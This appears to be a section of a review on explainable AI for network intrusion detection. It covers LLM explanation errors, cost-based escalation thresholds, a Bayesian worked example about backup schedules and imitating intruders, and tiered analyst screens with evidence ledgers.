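*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* has this problem in a sentence it proposes for forensic reports, based on the SHAP values for one network connection. The sentence says that large volumes of data, persistent connections and asymmetry in packet size together form "a statistical anomaly consistent with exfiltrating behavior". But the feature cited for large volumes measures bytes per second, which can be high for a tiny transfer, and the feature cited for asymmetry in packet size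 counts packets. The sentence also omits the average size of the packets sent, which lowered the score.

Language models can make similar mistakes. In an example from *eX-NIDS* (2025), a framework for explaining intrusion alerts with language models, GPT-4 listed a high source port, 57050, among the signs of an attack, although computers routinely pick such ports for outgoing connections. It also flagged the connection's duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, about 72 minutes, as a possible sign of data theft. That value is 47 milliseconds below the maximum for a 32-bit microsecond counter, so it probably came from a counter that wrapped around. An analyst could catch this error only if she saw the raw value and knew which system had recorded it.

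A better screen would have one section explaining the detector's output and another for evidence from the organisation's records. Each item in the second section would include its source, the time of the record and a link to the original. The AI companion in the university SOC already keeps each query and the raw reply, so analysts can trace a claim to the search behind it. One analyst told Banstola and colleagues that trusting the companion more would require seeing "how the Companion got to the conclusion".

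The second section also needs to include evidence against the verdict and checks that failed. Tsegai and colleagues built a multi-agent system that keeps a ledger of the proposed verdict, the challenge to it, the evidence, the final decision and any remaining gaps. They suggest adding account roles, each machine's purpose, approved maintenance and change records to the sources the system can search. They have not yet studied how analysts use the ledger.

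One reason to keep such a ledger is that uncertainty tends to disappear from reports. On 26 of the 108 tickets at the university, the analyst deleted the companion's stated uncertainty before filing. Many of these analysts had probably resolved it with their own knowledge, as with the students' tunnels, but someone reading the ticket later can't tell whether the analyst resolved the doubt or only deleted it. The ledger should therefore record the fact that resolved the doubt.

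Analysts also need to know what has already been done about the event. In four of the seven cases where the companion called a ticket malicious and the analyst called it benign, a firewall had already dropped the traffic. In two other cases, analysts deleted a recommended action because someone had already disabled the account or a firewall had already blocked the traffic.

### When to investigate

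A probability of 0.55 becomes useful once the analyst has a threshold to compare it with. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, C_FP the cost of a needless investigation and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Investigating is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The rule assumes that an investigation finds any attack that took place, and it doesn't charge for investigations that turn out to be justified.

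Chowdhury and Tanvir designed what they call a decision-aware display around this rule. It first calibrates the detector's raw scores by fitting a curve that maps them to observed frequencies. It then shows the calibrated probability, an uncertainty band and a recommendation based on the costs. They used UNSW-NB15 to simulate the display's effect, with their ten-to-one cost ratio and threshold of 0.09.

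| Detector | Display and assumed behaviour | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only; escalate at a raw score of 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score; escalate at 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Decision-aware; escalate at a calibrated 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only; escalate at a raw score of 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
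| Random forest | Raw score; escalate at 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Decision-aware; escalate at a calibrated 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The decision-aware display had by far the lowest cost with both detectors, and it also did best when Chowdhury and Tanvir varied the cost ratio from 5:1 to 20:1. But the simulated analysts always follow their assigned rule, so the simulation only compares thresholds. It doesn't show that seeing a raw score makes people wait for 0.7, or that people would accept a recommendation to escalate an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless. With the random forest, the raw score didn't even cause the assumed harm, because the total cost fell slightly.

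The dataset also favours a low threshold, because it contains more attacks than harmless traffic. The two parts of its standard split have 37,000 and 56,000 harmless records, so escalating every alert in either part would cost at most 56,000, less than a quarter of the cost with the label-only display. A real SOC cannot escalate everything, and it could use a threshold of 0.09 only if the calibrated probabilities reflected how rare attacks are there.

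The uncertainty bands should be centred on the threshold, which would be an easy fix. A safety rule escalates alerts in the highest-uncertainty band, 0.45 to 0.55, even if they fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.09, no alert in that band can fall below it, so the rule has no effect. An alert at 0.09 is the closest possible call, yet it gets the label "low uncertainty".

Chowdhury and Tanvir have also planned an experiment in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts with all three displays. It would test the assumption about behaviour that the simulated benefit depends on.

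### The server alert with a backup schedule

Suppose that a needless investigation of the server alert has a loss of 1 and a missed attack has a loss of 9. The threshold for investigating is then an attack probability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. At a probability of 0.55, closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 and investigating it has an expected loss of 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so the analyst should investigate.

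The software now searches for a backup schedule that matches the server, the time and the approximate size of the transfer, and finds one. Suppose it would find a match for 80% of harmless transfers and 4% of malicious ones. A match is then 20 times as likely if the transfer is harmless. The odds of an attack were 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22, and dividing them by 20 gives 0.061, a probability of about 0.06. The expected loss is now 0.52 for closing the alert and 0.94 for investigating it, so the analyst can close it.

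The same figures show why a screen must distinguish a search that found no match from one that didn't run:

| Result of the search | Probability of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule matches | 0.06 | Close |
| The software read the schedule and found no match | 0.85 | Investigate |
| The software couldn't read the schedule | 0.55 | Investigate |

A missing match is evidence of an attack here because most harmless transfers would match a scheduled backup. If the software couldn't open the schedule, the analyst has learned nothing, and reporting "no matching backup found" would be misleading.

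To change the decision, evidence must lower the probability from 0.55 to 0.10, so it must be at least 11 times as likely in the harmless case as in the malicious one. The schedule exceeds that ratio, but a clean reputation for the destination address probably wouldn't reach it.

The analyst may also be able to run a quick check before deciding whether to close or investigate the alert. Suppose looking up the transfer in the backup software's job log takes a minute, which counts as a loss of 0.05, and the log reliably shows whether the transfer was a backup. That loss is much smaller than the expected loss from closing the alert unchecked. The most useful line on the screen may therefore be one that names the easiest check that could change the verdict.

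The figure of 0.06 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the detector is calibrated for alerts like this one. If more than 69% of such alerts with a score of 0.55 turned out to be attacks, the schedule would not be enough to close the alert. If fewer than 10% did, the analyst could have closed it without any context. A detector can be calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for large night transfers.

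The second assumption is that, once we know whether a transfer is harmless or malicious, the chance of a matching schedule does not depend on the hour, the size or the detector's other inputs. This is doubtful, because harmless transfers at two in the morning are more likely to be scheduled backups than harmless transfers at noon. If the detector has already lowered the score because this server's night traffic is usually harmless, dividing the odds by 20 counts part of that evidence twice. If only a factor of 5 is new information, the probability falls to 0.20 and the analyst should still investigate.

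A SOC could reduce this problem by estimating the two percentages from past transfers that resemble the alert. It would have plenty of harmless transfers but perhaps no thefts, so the 4% will often be a guess.

### An intruder who imitates the backup

An intruder who has read the backup schedule can start copying at 02:10 and stop at about 40 gigabytes. The theft would then match the schedule as reliably as a real backup does, so the match doesn't help distinguish them and the probability should stay at 0.55.

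The intruder chose the hour and the size to fit the schedule, which breaks the independence assumption. This can also break calibration, because the meaning of a 0.55 score comes from earlier attacks. An intruder who copies the server's normal activity may get a lower score than an equally dangerous one who doesn't.

The analyst can't know which kind of intruder she faces, and even a small share of imitators can make the alert unsafe to close. If a share s of intruders imitate the backup, a malicious transfer matches the schedule with probability 0.80s + 0.04(1 − s). The alert is safe to close only if this probability is at most 0.80 / 11, or about 0.073, so s can be at most about 4%. If one intruder in twenty imitates backups, the analyst should investigate despite the match.

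The software should therefore prefer evidence that an intruder on the server can't easily arrange. The backup system's job log is better evidence than the schedule if it records the same destination and number of bytes. Counting the night's transfers also helps, because if the real backup also ran, there will be two transfers but only one scheduled backup. An intruder who controls the backup system could defeat both checks, but gaining that control requires much more than reading a schedule.

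### What each person would see

A fact belongs on the first screen if it could move the alert across the threshold, whichever tier the reader is in. This differs from CORTEX, whose examples reserve some facts for the higher tiers. The Tier 1 analyst's screen for the server alert might contain:

- **Event:** At 02:10, this server sent 40 gigabytes to an address it hadn't used in the past 30 days. Nothing blocked the transfer.
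- **Probability of an attack:** 0.55 from the detector alone and 0.06 with the backup schedule. Investigate above 0.10.
- **Evidence for a backup:** The schedule lists a job of about this size on this server at 02:10. Source: backup schedule, read at 02:12, last edited three weeks ago.
- **Evidence for an attack:** The destination is new. The detector has already counted this.
- **Not checked:** Who owns the destination address, because the lookup failed.
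- **Next step:** Find the transfer in the backup system's job log. Close the alert if it is there, and investigate if it isn't.

The analyst doesn't need the feature contributions to make this decision, so the interface can leave them out until she asks for them. It should show them on the first screen when there is little other evidence, such as when an employee's activity log is the only record of what happened.

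The Tier 3 analyst, who may want to stop the detector from flagging this backup every night, would see all of this and also:

- the connection records, the program that sent the data, the account it ran under and recent logins to the server
- the schedule's edit history and a list of accounts that can read it
- any other large transfers from the server that night
- the four groups of features, the total for all other features and the comparison set
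- a draft exception limited to this server, program, destination and hour, with the past alerts it would have closed

The last item matters because an exception for all large night transfers would also let the imitating intruder through.

The model maintainer wants to know whether the detector is working properly, so her screen would contain:

- the value and contribution of every feature, with the base value of −1.0 and the final log-odds of 0.2
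- the comparison set, the version of SHAP and its settings, and the version of the detector
- the share of past alerts scored between 0.50 and 0.60 that proved malicious, and the number of alerts behind that figure
- similar transfers that the detector flagged, with the final verdict on each and whether the analyst reached it independently of the detector

She can still see the Tier 1 screen because the false alarm may have come from a missing input, such as the backup schedule.

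There is some evidence for adding context in stages. In *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) gave an alert-ranking program three levels of information: the alert itself, the chain of system events that led up to it, and the events that followed. They tested the program on recordings of attacks on two systems, Cadets and Theia. With the earlier events added, the share of attack alerts ranked in the top five was up to 28.6 percentage points higher on Cadets, and up to 75 points higher on Theia, than with simpler ways of ordering the queue.

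Adding later events had mixed results. Adding 40 minutes of them improved the average position of an attack alert on Theia from 22.0 to 8.5, but the benefit varied with the length of the period. Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that richer context doesn't always help and that a system should add it when an alert needs it. In their example of a single attack, earlier events were enough to confirm one alert, while another stayed ambiguous until later events revealed the intruder's next steps.

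These results are tentative. A gain of 75 points within five places suggests that the Theia test contained only four attack alerts. The study also tested a program rather than analysts, who can get tired or skip long explanations, so it can't show how much context an analyst should see at first.

### The costs of adding context

Waiting for context can give an intruder more time to act. Karunasingha and colleagues call their third level "projection", but in the test it consisted of events recorded after the alert. To get the improvement on Theia, a SOC would have to wait 40 minutes.

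Computing the attributions takes much less time. In tests by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, the protocol-aware version of DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, SHAP took between 0.25 and 2 seconds, and LIME took about 1.7 seconds. Even the graph explanations that Dhanuka and Rastogi tested usually took only seconds. Delays are more likely to come from searching other systems, and one user of the university companion said the tool could take a while to produce a report.

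The software also needs access to sensitive data. Banstola and colleagues ran the university companion on a local machine so that the logs and ownership records it searched stayed inside the organisation. They also kept its code private because it would reveal which sources the SOC consults and where its coverage ends. An intruder who could read the "not checked" line on the Tier 1 screen would learn of similar gaps, so the SOC would have to protect the explanations as well as the data behind them.

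Outdated records can reverse a decision. Suppose old backup jobs stay on the schedule and raise a malicious transfer's chance of a match from 4% to 8%. A match is then only 10 times as likely for a harmless transfer as for a malicious one, so the probability that the transfer is malicious is 0.11 and the analyst should investigate. A backup missing from the schedule causes the opposite problem, because the harmless transfer then gets a 0.85 probability of being malicious. Showing when someone last edited a record helps, but a recent date doesn't prove that the entry is correct.

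Someone also has to keep the costs and probabilities up to date. Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge that the cost of an error depends on the machine and can change over time. If the server held customer records and a missed attack cost 99 times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold would be 0.01, so a probability of 0.06 would warrant an investigation. The maintainer would have to recheck calibration after every detector update, and the likelihood of a schedule match would change whenever the storage team changed how it ran backups. A small SOC might do better with two or three well-maintained sources than with a dozen neglected ones.

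Designers may also guess wrongly about what analysts want. At the university, some analysts checked every outside address before looking at internal logs, while others identified the internal machine first and stopped if they found a harmless explanation. The companion let them write their own instructions for how it should investigate and lay out its reports. Banstola and colleagues measured how closely the final reports matched the companion's drafts:

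| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity between draft and final report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The analysts who wrote their own instructions may have been the companion's most enthusiastic users, and a report that closely matches the draft may be one that nobody checked carefully. But the revised default changed only the layout, and analysts still kept more of those drafts. So it seems sensible to let analysts choose an explanation's order and format. They shouldn't be able to remove the evidence against the verdict or the list of failed checks, because an analyst in a hurry might remove those first.
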